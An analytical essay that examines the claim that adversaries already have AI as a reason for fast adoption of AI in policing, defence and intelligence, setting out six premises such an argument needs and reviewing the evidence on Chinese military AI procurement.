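# "Our adversaries already have it": judging a common argument for adopting AI in police, military and intelligence work

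## The argument and who makes it

One of the most common reasons governments give for adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in policing, defence and intelligence work is that an adversary already has it. An official states that a rival power, a criminal network or a terrorist group is using AI, and concludes that the official's own side must adopt it too, usually faster than the ordinary rules allow. The *adversary claim* is the statement about the opponent, when an official gives it as a reason to adopt AI. Legislators who fund such systems, inspectors who check them and journalists who write about them often hear this claim, but seldom with much evidence.

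President Donald Trump made the argument on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI across the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In its opening section, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. He wrote that competitors meanwhile kept building and deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no competitor or system and gave no example, though a classified annex, due within 90 days, may do so. Later in the memorandum, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to give priority to collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, which is roughly what a reader would need to check the opening section. That order has no deadline, though many of the orders about adoption have deadlines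 of 90 or 120 days.

Five months earlier, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, had issued an AI strategy memo that instead put the United States ahead. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a "race" and wrote that "speed wins". He said the US military must "build on its lead over our adversaries" and that it holds data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate".

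So one call for speed starts from lost time and the other from a lead. The two do not flatly contradict each other, since Trump also wrote of continuing to hold "technical overmatch", meaning superiority, and a country that is narrowly ahead has reason to hurry. But if being behind and being ahead both lead to "faster", the opponent's actual position has little effect on the conclusion. In a *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, the head of Britain's armed forces went further, arguing that the side which adopts technology faster than its opponent will win, a claim that doesn't rely on any fact about a particular opponent. A useful question for an official who reasons this way is what discovery about the other side would justify going slower.

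Trump's directive opens with the claim about adversaries, but a good part of the rest addresses a problem with American companies. The one "capability gap" that Trump ordered agencies to close is between the AI models on sale to the public and those that national security staff can use. Vinh X. Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Nguyen argues in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, that the directive's purpose is to manage the government's dependence on private suppliers. Much of the detail supports Nguyen's argument, since agencies must buy from several vendors and make sure that no company can switch off a system the forces rely on.

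### Intelligence chiefs and police forces

John Ratcliffe, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), made the argument on 30 June 2026 at a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, which supplies the agency. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) argued that adoption must continue because AI's advance worldwide raises the stakes in the competition with adversaries. He said, "We can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging technology." As a result, the CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months. A major purchase used to take as long as 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment.

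Ratcliffe said little about the adversaries themselves. He said they work "to steal and manipulate America's advancements", which again suggests that the United States is ahead. His one battlefield example was the very short life expectancy of Russian recruits who reach the front in Ukraine, largely because of drones, and there the technology is being used against the adversary. An agency head cannot disclose in public what the agency knows about a rival, so the speech's lack of detail does not prove that the case is weak, but it does mean that somebody with clearance has to ask for the rest of the evidence.

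A year earlier, Lakshmi Raman, director of the CIA's AI office, had already called AI a "strategic necessity" because adversaries "are moving quickly", according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). In Britain, Anne Keast-Butler, head of the signals intelligence and cyber security agency GCHQ, spoke on 27 May 2026 of "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead". Her lecture, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), was more specific than NSPM-11 in naming China as a power with sophisticated cyber, intelligence and military capabilities. Her closing advice, to go "as fast as we can, but with our eyes wide open", was more guarded than Ratcliffe's.

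In policing, the complaint is nearly always that the police are behind criminals. Harici's *Europol seeks faster AI access to combat sophisticated criminals* reports that Jürgen Ebner, deputy director of the European Union's police agency Europol, told Politico that criminals are having the "time of their lives" with AI while legal controls hold the police back. EU law requires the police to assess how an AI tool will affect data protection and fundamental rights. Ebner said this causes a delay of six to eight months and asked for a fast track in emergencies, such as a threat to life.

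The European Commission made the same complaint in draft legislation on 24 June 2026. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which would give Europol a new legal basis, states that criminals increasingly use AI, large-scale data exploitation and digital infrastructure "that no Member State can efficiently match alone". Agence Europe reported that the proposed remedy is to make Europol a hub that develops advanced tools for national forces, notably AI for analysing unstructured data.

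The Commission normally weighs the options for a new law in an impact assessment. It left capability and technology development out of this one, on the ground that this area already had broad support. The Commission therefore did not assess the part of the proposal that relies most on the adversary claim. The officials also reported that Europol's wider data powers, in force since 2022, had shown no negative effect on fundamental rights "due to the safeguards in place". A few lines later, they listed complex data protection processes among the things that slow the police down. Protect Not Surveil, a coalition of campaigners, objected in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) that this is the third Europol reform in six years to enlarge the agency's powers and budget.

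British ministers have made a similar argument. In January 2026, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said that criminals were growing more sophisticated while some forces were "still fighting crime with analogue methods" (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*). The government's white paper described more mundane problems: ageing systems, manual processes, poor data, and forces that each make their own purchases. *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (Science and Technology in Policing, 2026), the police's announcement of a national AI centre, emphasises less desk work and faster investigations. These may be good reasons to buy software, but they don't depend on criminals using AI, and they don't justify skipping checks.

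### What officials claim, and about whom

The claim about adversaries takes three forms. The simplest is that they have AI, as when Ebner says that criminals are abusing it now. An outsider can in principle check this against case files, seized devices, captured equipment or intelligence reports.

*They will soon have it* is a forecast, and forecasts vary in quality. The policing minister in Rishi Sunak's government told chief constables in a *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, "Criminals will be sure to exploit advances, and so must we." It is hard to imagine an event that would prove this wrong. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* includes a more specific forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ. The centre expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology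 at scale across critical national infrastructure. Because the forecast gives a date, a likelihood, a method and a target, people can prepare for it now and later check whether it was right. The centre advises getting the foundations of cyber security right, much of which takes no AI.

The argument in NSPM-11 takes the form *they use it without scruple*. The complaint is that the opponent has fewer checks on how it uses AI, though its systems may be no better. Officials can conclude either that their own side must shed checks to keep up or that the checks are part of what it is defending. On paper the White House chose to keep them, promising to accelerate "in line with American values" and with "rigorous oversight". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, dismissed the language on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,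 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Speeches mix these forms, so a listener who accepts that rivals are working on AI can also end up accepting that they have it, that it works and that nothing restrains them.

The kind of opponent also matters. The American memoranda are mostly about states. States hide their programmes, so outsiders learn about them late and imperfectly. States also watch and respond to what others do, and they can sign agreements.

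Criminals sign no agreements, but their crimes leave victims, complaints and court records, so a police force that claims criminals already use AI ought to be able to point to cases. Saying that they use it without scruple adds nothing to the argument, because criminals break rules by definition, and nobody wrote data protection law for the police on the assumption that criminals would obey it.

Terrorist groups are the third kind of opponent, and official language about them can be even vaguer. In its plans for 2026, Europol (2025) tasked its counter-terrorism centre with addressing how terrorists and violent extremists exploit "a widening range of emerging technologies", a phrase that does not single out AI.

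Officials sometimes merge different kinds of adversary. In March 2025, Europol warned that AI is accelerating organised crime and described that crime as increasingly entangled with state-sponsored destabilisation, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). The overlap may well be real, but a foreign intelligence service's skill with AI is a poor reason for a police force to buy a tool it will mostly use on ordinary criminals such as burglars.

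### What the institutions want AI for

"Adopting AI" covers very different things. In *target selection*, software sorts images, signals and other sensor data and proposes objects or people to strike. US forces used AI in operations against Iran, and in June 2026 the Pentagon opened the way to wider use of it in choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2026). Until then, humans had taken the first step, but under the revised principles AI may initiate action while humans monitor it. An *autonomous weapon system* goes beyond this because, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. NSPM-11 also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons.

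*Intelligence analysis* consists largely of sifting, translating and writing. The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" that draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, its deputy director Michael Ellis said in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He said the agency had recently generated an intelligence report with AI for the first time, and that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Drafting a key judgment is fairly close to doing that thinking, however. GCHQ staff use the most advanced models to translate foreign languages and search very large collections of data.

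In *cyber defence*, GCHQ has drawn up plans for AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to detect and flag threats to infrastructure, airlines and telecoms firms. Officials expect the system to be working within five years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*. That schedule is less urgent than a speech about a narrowing window would suggest.

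*Facial recognition* compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of known faces. The live version checks people as they walk past a camera. Police also use AI for more routine work. In New Jersey, officers in several towns use it to draft incident reports, cameras in Trenton use it to track pedestrians and cars, and detectives in Cape May County used it to search for new clues to a boy's disappearance decades ago, according to News From The States' *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (2026). The Department of War wants to give leading AI models to all three million of its military and civilian staff.

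Even if adversaries do use AI for one of these purposes, that doesn't support adopting it for another. For example, a rival's targeting software doesn't justify having an officer in New Jersey write reports with a chatbot. When an official says that opponents "have AI", it is sensible to ask which system they have, what task they use it for, and whether the system up for approval would help counter it.

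### Testing and limits

Officials who make the adversary claim usually want relief from one of two kinds of rule. One is *test and evaluation*, which means checking, before and during use, that a system works, fails safely and resists attack. Much of it comes before *fielding*, when the people who will use the system in operations receive it. The White House definitions give a fair idea of what testers look for. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Robustness is the ability to keep doing so in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability is people's ability to monitor and correct the system. A face-matching program might be reliable on passport photographs but not robust, because it fails on a blurred still from a shop camera. NSPM-11 requires such testing and orders standard methods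 for it, while Hegseth's January memo counts test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding.

A *restraint norm* is a law, treaty, policy or shared expectation that limits how anyone may use a capability. For example, the EU's AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public spaces, although member states can allow exceptions, especially for the most serious crimes. A system can pass every test and still fall under such a limit, because the objection is to the use. Testing takes time, so an opponent's progress can at least be relevant to how much of it to do, but it is much less obvious why that progress should affect whether to scan the faces of passers-by. Ebner treated these questions separately. Harici reported that the emergency procedure would shorten the assessments but leave the EU's red lines on profiling and live facial recognition unchanged.

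## Writing the argument out as six premises

The adversary claim is about an opponent, but the conclusion officials draw from it, "adopt this system now", is about their own side. It takes several more premises to get there. Suppose an army asks for software that picks out targets in drone video because a rival army already has such software. In full, the argument runs:

1. *Possession premise*: the rival has the capability.
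2. *Use premise*: the rival uses it in real operations, beyond trials and announcements.
3. *Effect premise*: that use gives the rival a real advantage or does real harm.
4. *Remedy premise*: adopting the proposed system would offset that advantage better than the alternatives.
5. *Pace premise*: waiting for normal testing and review would cost more than it saves.
6. *Balance premise*: the gain exceeds the side effects, including the rival's reaction and the loss of agreed limits.

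Therefore, the army should adopt this system now.

An official who says "they already have it" has supplied only the possession premise. The conclusion also needs the other five, and any of them can be false while the possession premise is true. The rival's software may never have left the laboratory, or it may be in service but misidentify tractors as tanks. Camouflage netting may defeat it for a fraction of what a copy would cost. If only the pace premise is false, the army should still adopt the system, but after the usual tests. If the balance premise is false, the army loses more than it gains, perhaps because the rival responds by letting its own software fire without human approval.

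Philosophers call reasoning from a goal to an action practical reasoning. In *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes*, Walton and Godden (2005) list five questions for testing such arguments: whether other means would reach the goal, whether the proposed means is the best or an acceptable one, whether the person can carry it out, whether it has bad side effects, and whether the person has other goals that conflict with this one. None of these questions is about what anyone else has. An opponent's capability can make a goal more urgent, but the choice of means still needs its own defence. Most of that defence falls under the remedy premise, including whether the agency can carry out the plan, since software does little for a force without the data or trained staff to run it. Side effects and conflicting goals fall under the balance premise.

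### Where the argument slips

Speakers often move from "they have it" to "adopt it now" by using "AI" to mean quite different tools. In January 2026 Alex Murray, who leads on AI for Britain's police chiefs, called the new national AI centre necessary partly because "we know criminals are adopting it as we speak", according to Science and Technology in Policing. Criminals use AI to write phishing emails, clone voices and fake intimate images. The centre opened in June as PoliceAI, and its first large pilots are of software that sorts and summarises digital evidence, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. In the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Policing will always use artificial intelligence responsibly*, Murray warned of "falling behind the criminals" and then praised AI for automating administrative tasks. PoliceAI will also give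 forces tools to detect deepfakes, and criminals' use of AI is relevant to the case for those tools.

Another mistake is to assume that a rival who has an AI system is using it. Trump's June memorandum grouped developing, deploying and employing AI in one sentence, so a reader can't tell which competitor has done which. The Department of War is more careful about its own systems. In his January memo, Hegseth ordered metrics for "AI system usage and mission impact" to judge whether the department's push was succeeding. He evidently expects that staff might have a system and not use it, or use it with little effect, and the same could be true of a rival's staff.

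Using a technology doesn't guarantee success either. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland believed that new sensors and electronics might prove as revolutionary as the helicopter or the tank. Abou-Elias and Hartung recall in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures and that the technology did not change the course of the war. They are critics of the Pentagon's AI policy and the example suits their case, but it is a good one. An analyst in Hanoi could have truthfully reported that the Americans had the electronic battlefield and were using it, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that North Vietnam needed one too.

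Crime figures need the same care. In 2025 the FBI received over 22,000 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble accounted for just over $5 million of that, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low. But the losses don't measure how much AI added to fraud, because some of these victims would probably have lost their money to an ordinary phone call.

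Officials and their advisers also tend to assume that countering AI requires using AI. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes criminal use of AI as "at an early stage" but accelerating, and concludes that the police must take a more "AI-driven approach". That may be right for some tasks, such as sorting huge quantities of fake images, but it doesn't follow from criminals' use of AI alone. A *countermeasure* defeats an opponent's capability without copying it, and many are cheap. For example, a bank clerk can defeat a cloned voice without any software by ringing the customer back on a known number.

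Finally, officials treat a reason to adopt a system as a reason to skip testing it. Hegseth made the pace premise an order when he told his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", alignment being how far a system does what its users intend. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and he wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Abou-Elias and Hartung object that the department now measures success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how well the technology performs. Their objection is slightly overstated, given Hegseth's order to measure mission impact, but he did make speed of deployment a focus of the monthly reports to his deputies.

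An agency that badly needs a system has more reason to want it to work. According to the law firm CMS's *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026), West Midlands Police used AI to help build the case for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa, and the AI invented an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham. The police failed to check the AI's output during use, and anyone with a fixture list could have caught the error in minutes. Not all supporters of fast adoption want to drop testing. Trump's memorandum keeps it, and the British government has promised independent tests of police AI for accuracy and bias.

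### Multiplying the premises

Some arithmetic shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose that everyone accepts the possession premise, and that each of the other five has a 0.8 chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The chance that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, gives words of likelihood fixed meanings in its *Analytic Standards* (2015). "Very likely" starts at 80 per cent, and "unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent. So five premises that each just qualify as very likely make up an argument that is unlikely to hold, with a probability of about 33 per cent. For the argument to be more likely than not to hold, each premise needs a probability of about 87 per cent, and for it to reach 80 per cent, each needs about 96 per cent. Clermont's *Death of paradox* examines a legal version of this problem, known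 as the conjunction paradox, in which a claimant can show that each element of a case is more probable than not, while the elements together are less probable than not.

Some people distrust this kind of calculation, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the Multiple-Stage Fallacy. His main example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 per cent chance, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Yudkowsky says people make three mistakes. They don't adjust the probability of each later stage to assume that the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. And they avoid high probabilities such as 0.95, so a sceptic can push any estimate towards zero by listing more stages.

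Yudkowsky had attacked Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cronyics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his figures did allow for the earlier stages, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, someone who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

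The complaints are fair warnings about how to choose the numbers. If a rival has kept a targeting system in service through two years of war, the system probably helps, so the effect premise should get more than 0.8 once the use premise is established. A critic also shouldn't split the remedy premise into four parts and lower the product for each one. The product is less informative than the individual numbers. Four premises at 0.95 and one at 0.4 also give 0.33, but then the official knows which premise needs work.

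The 0.33 is the probability that this particular argument for adoption holds, not the probability that adoption is wise. The British government reports that, in a kidnapping case, AI went through 800 hours of footage in three hours and helped to produce an early guilty plea. If that result holds up, it is a reason to buy the software whether or not kidnappers use AI. A police force should then argue from the hours saved and leave the adversary out. It will find it harder to justify buying the software now, because saving staff time is seldom too urgent to wait for a test.

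### Two requests with the same reason

In an invented example, two police forces ask the same police authority for software. One wants deepfake detection software, which estimates whether a recording is genuine or synthetic, because fraudsters clone the voices of victims' relatives. The other wants software that predicts where crimes will occur, and gives the same reason.

The two cases are identical up to the effect premise. In both, fraudsters have voice cloning, they use it and people lose money. An authority that looked only at the adversary claim would have to grant both requests or neither.

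The two programs differ on the remedy premise. The detector addresses the cloned voice itself. If the victim or a bank has kept a recording, the detector may help an investigator establish that the voice was synthetic. The other program uses past records to estimate which streets are likely to have burglaries or car thefts. Sending a patrol to those streets can't intercept a cloned voice on a telephone call, quite possibly from abroad. If the authority gives this second program a 0.05 chance of offsetting voice fraud better than the alternatives, and leaves the other four premises at 0.8 each, the whole argument has about a 0.02 chance of holding.

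That doesn't mean that the first force should get its detector. Many scam calls leave no recording, and a detector used after the transfer won't by itself bring the money back. A campaign telling families to hang up and ring back might prevent more losses. The force should also show that the product works on poor-quality phone audio. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a testing scheme that may supply some of this evidence. The scheme is to set consistent standards for judging detection tools. The government says testers are trying the tools on problems such as impersonation and fraud, to find where they work well and where they need to improve.

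The second force might have a decent case that its software would reduce burglary. It would have to support that case with evidence about burglary, and the authority could then weigh the usual objections to predictive policing without needing to consider cloned voices.

### How much proof, and who has to supply it

Someone who has to defend a country may think that waiting for proof of every premise is a worse mistake than acting without it. A capable rival hides its programmes, so proof that a system is in use and effective may arrive only with the first defeat, when it is too late to build an answer and train people to use it. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records a debate among Harvard students in which the team defending current US policy argued similarly that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better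 than a perfect one tomorrow. Their opponents answered that speed doesn't produce security without governance, clear requirements and supply chains to support it.

The defenders are right that the probability alone doesn't settle the matter. Legal theorists have worked out why, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the rule for criminal trials. A court should convict when the odds of guilt exceed the cost of convicting an innocent person divided by the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Carried over to adoption, with *p* as the probability that the argument holds, the rule is to adopt when

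*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of wrongly adopting / cost of wrongly refusing.

If both mistakes are equally bad, *p* must exceed 0.5. If wrongly adopting is nine times as bad, *p* must exceed 0.9, and if wrongly refusing is nine times as bad, it need only exceed 0.1. The 0.33 from the earlier example would therefore justify adoption if wrongly refusing were a little more than twice as bad as wrongly adopting, which is quite possible against a dangerous opponent.

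However, the harm from a wrong decision depends on the system. *Burden of proof*, a law article, compares the choice to a doctor's decision whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The doctor weighs how likely the illness is, how the treatment affects the sick and the healthy, and whether there is another treatment. In his memo, Hegseth instead sets one ratio for everything, telling the department to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". His seven flagship projects include AI agents for office work and AI agents for battle management, up to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A bad office agent wastes money and leaks some files, while a bad battle agent can kill civilians or the army's own soldiers, possibly in the crisis that the hurry was meant to prepare for.

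The courts' three standards of proof offer a rough scale. The encyclopedia reads the ordinary civil standard as a probability above 0.5, "clear and convincing evidence" as about 0.75 to 0.8, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as 0.9 or 0.95. A small, reversible trial of transcription software might not need to meet even the civil standard, since the trial would itself produce evidence. For a face-matching system that can lead to arrests, "clear and convincing evidence" seems about right. The evidence that an autonomous weapon system reliably hits its intended targets should come close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. An official who wants to accept weaker evidence ought to show what would be lost by refusing that particular weapon.

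It also makes sense to ask for more proof where proof is easier to get. Evidence about a secretive state is scarce, so "more likely than not" may be a fair standard for the use and effect premises. An agency has less excuse for guessing about the remedy, pace and balance premises, which mostly concern its own system, timetable and rules, because it can test and document these. A police force also has little excuse for guessing about criminals. The encyclopedia reports the legal scholar Dale Nance's argument that a decision should rest on reasonably complete evidence, meaning everything a conscientious investigation would be expected to find. For a wave of voice-clone fraud, that would include complaints, bank records and perhaps a few recordings.

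The burden of proof should lie with whoever proposes the system. Under Walton and Godden's refinement of this rule, a legislator can ask "are there alternatives?" without evidence, and the official has to answer. If the official replies that the agency knows of none, a legislator who finds this inadequate must name one, such as the call-back rule. This works only if both sides can see the evidence. When it is secret, the duty to rebut has to pass to an inspector or committee with clearance.

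Such a reader can hold the agencies to their own rules. An ODNI directive requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and identify, where appropriate, what new information would change the judgment. The directive doesn't apply to purely law enforcement information, so police overseers would have to ask for the same things themselves.

When an agency can't wait for the evidence, its overseers can still put a time limit on the approval. Trump's memorandum sets a time limit for a different problem, suppliers that have repeatedly broken the new AI policy. An agency can get an exception to keep using such a supplier for at most one year, and must report it in writing to the White House within 30 days. Hegseth's memo sets no time limit on the waivers his board can grant.

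## Checking what rival militaries and intelligence services have

When the opponent is a state, even the premises that it has the technology and uses it are hard to check. States hide some of what they have and boast about things they don't, so an outsider must rely on traces. The table ranks the usual kinds of traces from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can support | How it misleads |
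|---|---|---|
| Speeches and doctrine | Leaders want the capability | Propaganda, or a plea for money |
| Patents and research papers | Someone has an idea or a prototype | Most inventions never reach a military unit |
| Procurement notices | The military wants to buy it | They record wishes and leave out secret purchases |
| Contract awards | Possession, if the supplier delivers | Many are trials, and some suppliers fail |
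| Parades and exercises | Possession and, in a realistic exercise, some skill in using it | Organisers script them |
| Captured hardware | Possession, and use of that machine | The parts don't reveal how much the software did alone |
| Observed use in war | Use, and the effect premise if someone counts hits and misses | Both sides publish their successes |

The ranking is rough, and an observer can learn more from a realistic exercise than from a single burnt circuit board. People misread procurement notices most often. An army that advertises for a system probably doesn't have it yet, at least in the form it wants. Such notices are good evidence of what a military is working towards, but they count slightly against the claim that "they already have it".

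Missing evidence is also hard to interpret. The US Air Force had the F-117 stealth attack aircraft in service for about five years before the Pentagon admitted in 1988 that it existed. A Soviet analyst who relied on public contracts would have missed it. Missing evidence should count for more when the capability is hard to hide, such as a drone an army uses by the thousand.

The table doesn't include a strong national AI industry, although officials often cite one. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a leaderboard on which the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. But Elbaum adds that access to leading models is necessary for a military edge, not sufficient, because forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them. This applies to China as well as the United States.

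### What China's military buys

The most detailed public work on Chinese military AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample of the model's work by hand.

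Of these notices, 2,090 gave a value. Together they came to $535.5 million, around a thousandth of China's military spending over the two years, and averaged about $256,000 each. The PLA awarded 1,249 contracts in the last eight months of 2024, a fifth more than the 1,039 in the same months of 2023, and their total value grew by 12.5 per cent. But the dataset leaves out classified contracts, which presumably include some of the most important, so it can't show that China spends little on military AI.

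For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) then gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA over the same two years. They had a language model translate the requests and read a large subset themselves. Some were very specific, such as one for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many concerned detecting submarines, an area where the PLA worries that the United States has an advantage.

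Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The researchers counted generously, including requests about space in which "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital mechanics and requests about network security that seldom mentioned AI. The notices are no longer online and CSET withholds the references, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to ask the researchers for the reference.

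Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the PLA adopted anything that came of these requests, or how well it worked. They still conclude that the United States should reform its own procurement and stay ahead in adopting AI responsibly. That may be sensible advice for dealing with a rival that is clearly trying hard to acquire AI. However, an official who cites the 9,000 requests as proof that China already has these systems is mistaken, because the requests show only what the PLA wanted to buy.

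The US government's public account of China's military AI is fairly cautious. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, describes the PLA as "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for warfare built around AI. It also says the PLA continued to experiment throughout 2024 and increasingly included lessons from Ukraine about AI and drones in its exercises. The report deserves more weight than a speech because the Pentagon can draw on classified intelligence and has no obvious reason to play down Chinese progress. But it describes 2024, so an official who relies on it now should be able to say what has changed since.

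### How a dozen tenders became an army's standard

Reporting on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose language models anyone can download, shows how a claim can lose its qualifications as people repeat it. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, reported that dozens of procurement documents over six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The Chinese military's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day. The paper concluded that adoption "remains nascent".

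Reuters, which saw the findings early, found a dozen tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to its story as carried in NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. Taipei Times (2025) included the caveat that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. Army Recognition's *Chinese army adopts DeepSeek to integrate AI into battlefield operations* then cited Reuters as reporting that China "is standardizing on DeepSeek across parts of the PLA". Someone who read only that article would think the use premise was settled.

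The Chinese research that Jamestown quotes is also less reliable than its technical detail suggests. One paper presents DeepSeek as small enough to run on drones. Researchers at a PLA artillery academy disagree, writing that the R1 model is too large for small autonomous platforms and that the "more compact" V3 suits them better. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so either the academy's researchers or someone who translated or summarized their work in English misunderstood the models. Other Chinese evaluators complained of unstable delays, results they could not reproduce when networks were under stress, and samples too small to support firm conclusions. The academy's researchers also warned that V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

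### What Chinese military authors complain about

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) covers results as well as plans. The researchers, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, reviewed news coverage and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals linked to the PLA. They found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. For speeding up combat decisions or making drones work together, they found "only conceptual discussions" and no concrete applications.

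The PLA showed off its progress at a parade in September 2025, and state newspapers praised the "high degree of intelligentization" of the forces taking part. The *People's Daily* gave three examples. One was uncrewed combat systems, and the other two would help to organise any large parade: simulations used for rehearsals, and AI to register and monitor the equipment.

Chinese authors write frankly that their military lacks real combat data, especially from under water and from the air. They worry that officers don't understand AI well enough to question it, and that an enemy could feed it false signals, maps and videos. An earlier CSET review of 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 found that many experts thought the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI, and some thought its testing was not rigorous enough.

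Some of the obstacles to using new weapons come from the units that receive them. The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China's rapid weapon development?* (2026) cites a Chinese article complaining that certain units treated new weapons as "treasured assets" and locked them away instead of using them. The complaint was about new equipment in general, and the article didn't say how many units do this. For those units, the possession premise is true but the use premise is false.

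China's military AI may also face a political obstacle. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give their subordinates a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. Software that relies on those reports, for example to judge whether units are ready to fight, will then repeat their errors. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the commission that runs China's armed forces, and found discussion of poor data and of falsified reports, but no article that connected the purges to the quality of military AI. Lim adds that the purges hardly affect software that doesn't rely on officers' reports, such as a program that looks for ships in satellite images.

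Complaints like these are better evidence than boasts, because publishing them brings the writers' army no prestige. But a researcher who writes that data are scarce may want funding for data. The complaints are a good reason to doubt that Chinese military AI works as advertised, but they don't establish that it works worse than American military AI, since one could compile a similar list from the Pentagon's own documents.

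Some enthusiastic Chinese articles about military AI themselves argue that China should adopt it because an adversary already has it. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reports that in 2026 *PLA Daily* pointed to the American use of AI against Iran and urged the PLA to move faster. An American official who quotes such a commentary as proof of Chinese capability is misreading a call for China to catch up.

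Lim's work also partly tests Trump's statement that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *PLA Daily* ran 45 articles in 2018 insisting that a human commander must make the final decision, and 153 in 2025. These are keyword counts from a controlled newspaper, and Lim treats them as evidence of what the PLA has publicly committed itself to, which may differ from what it does. Still, anyone who says that the PLA has no interest in human control should have evidence strong enough to outweigh its stated position.

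### How autonomous the drones in Ukraine are

The war in Ukraine provides the strongest kinds of evidence, because each side captures the other's drones and films its own attacks. Drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

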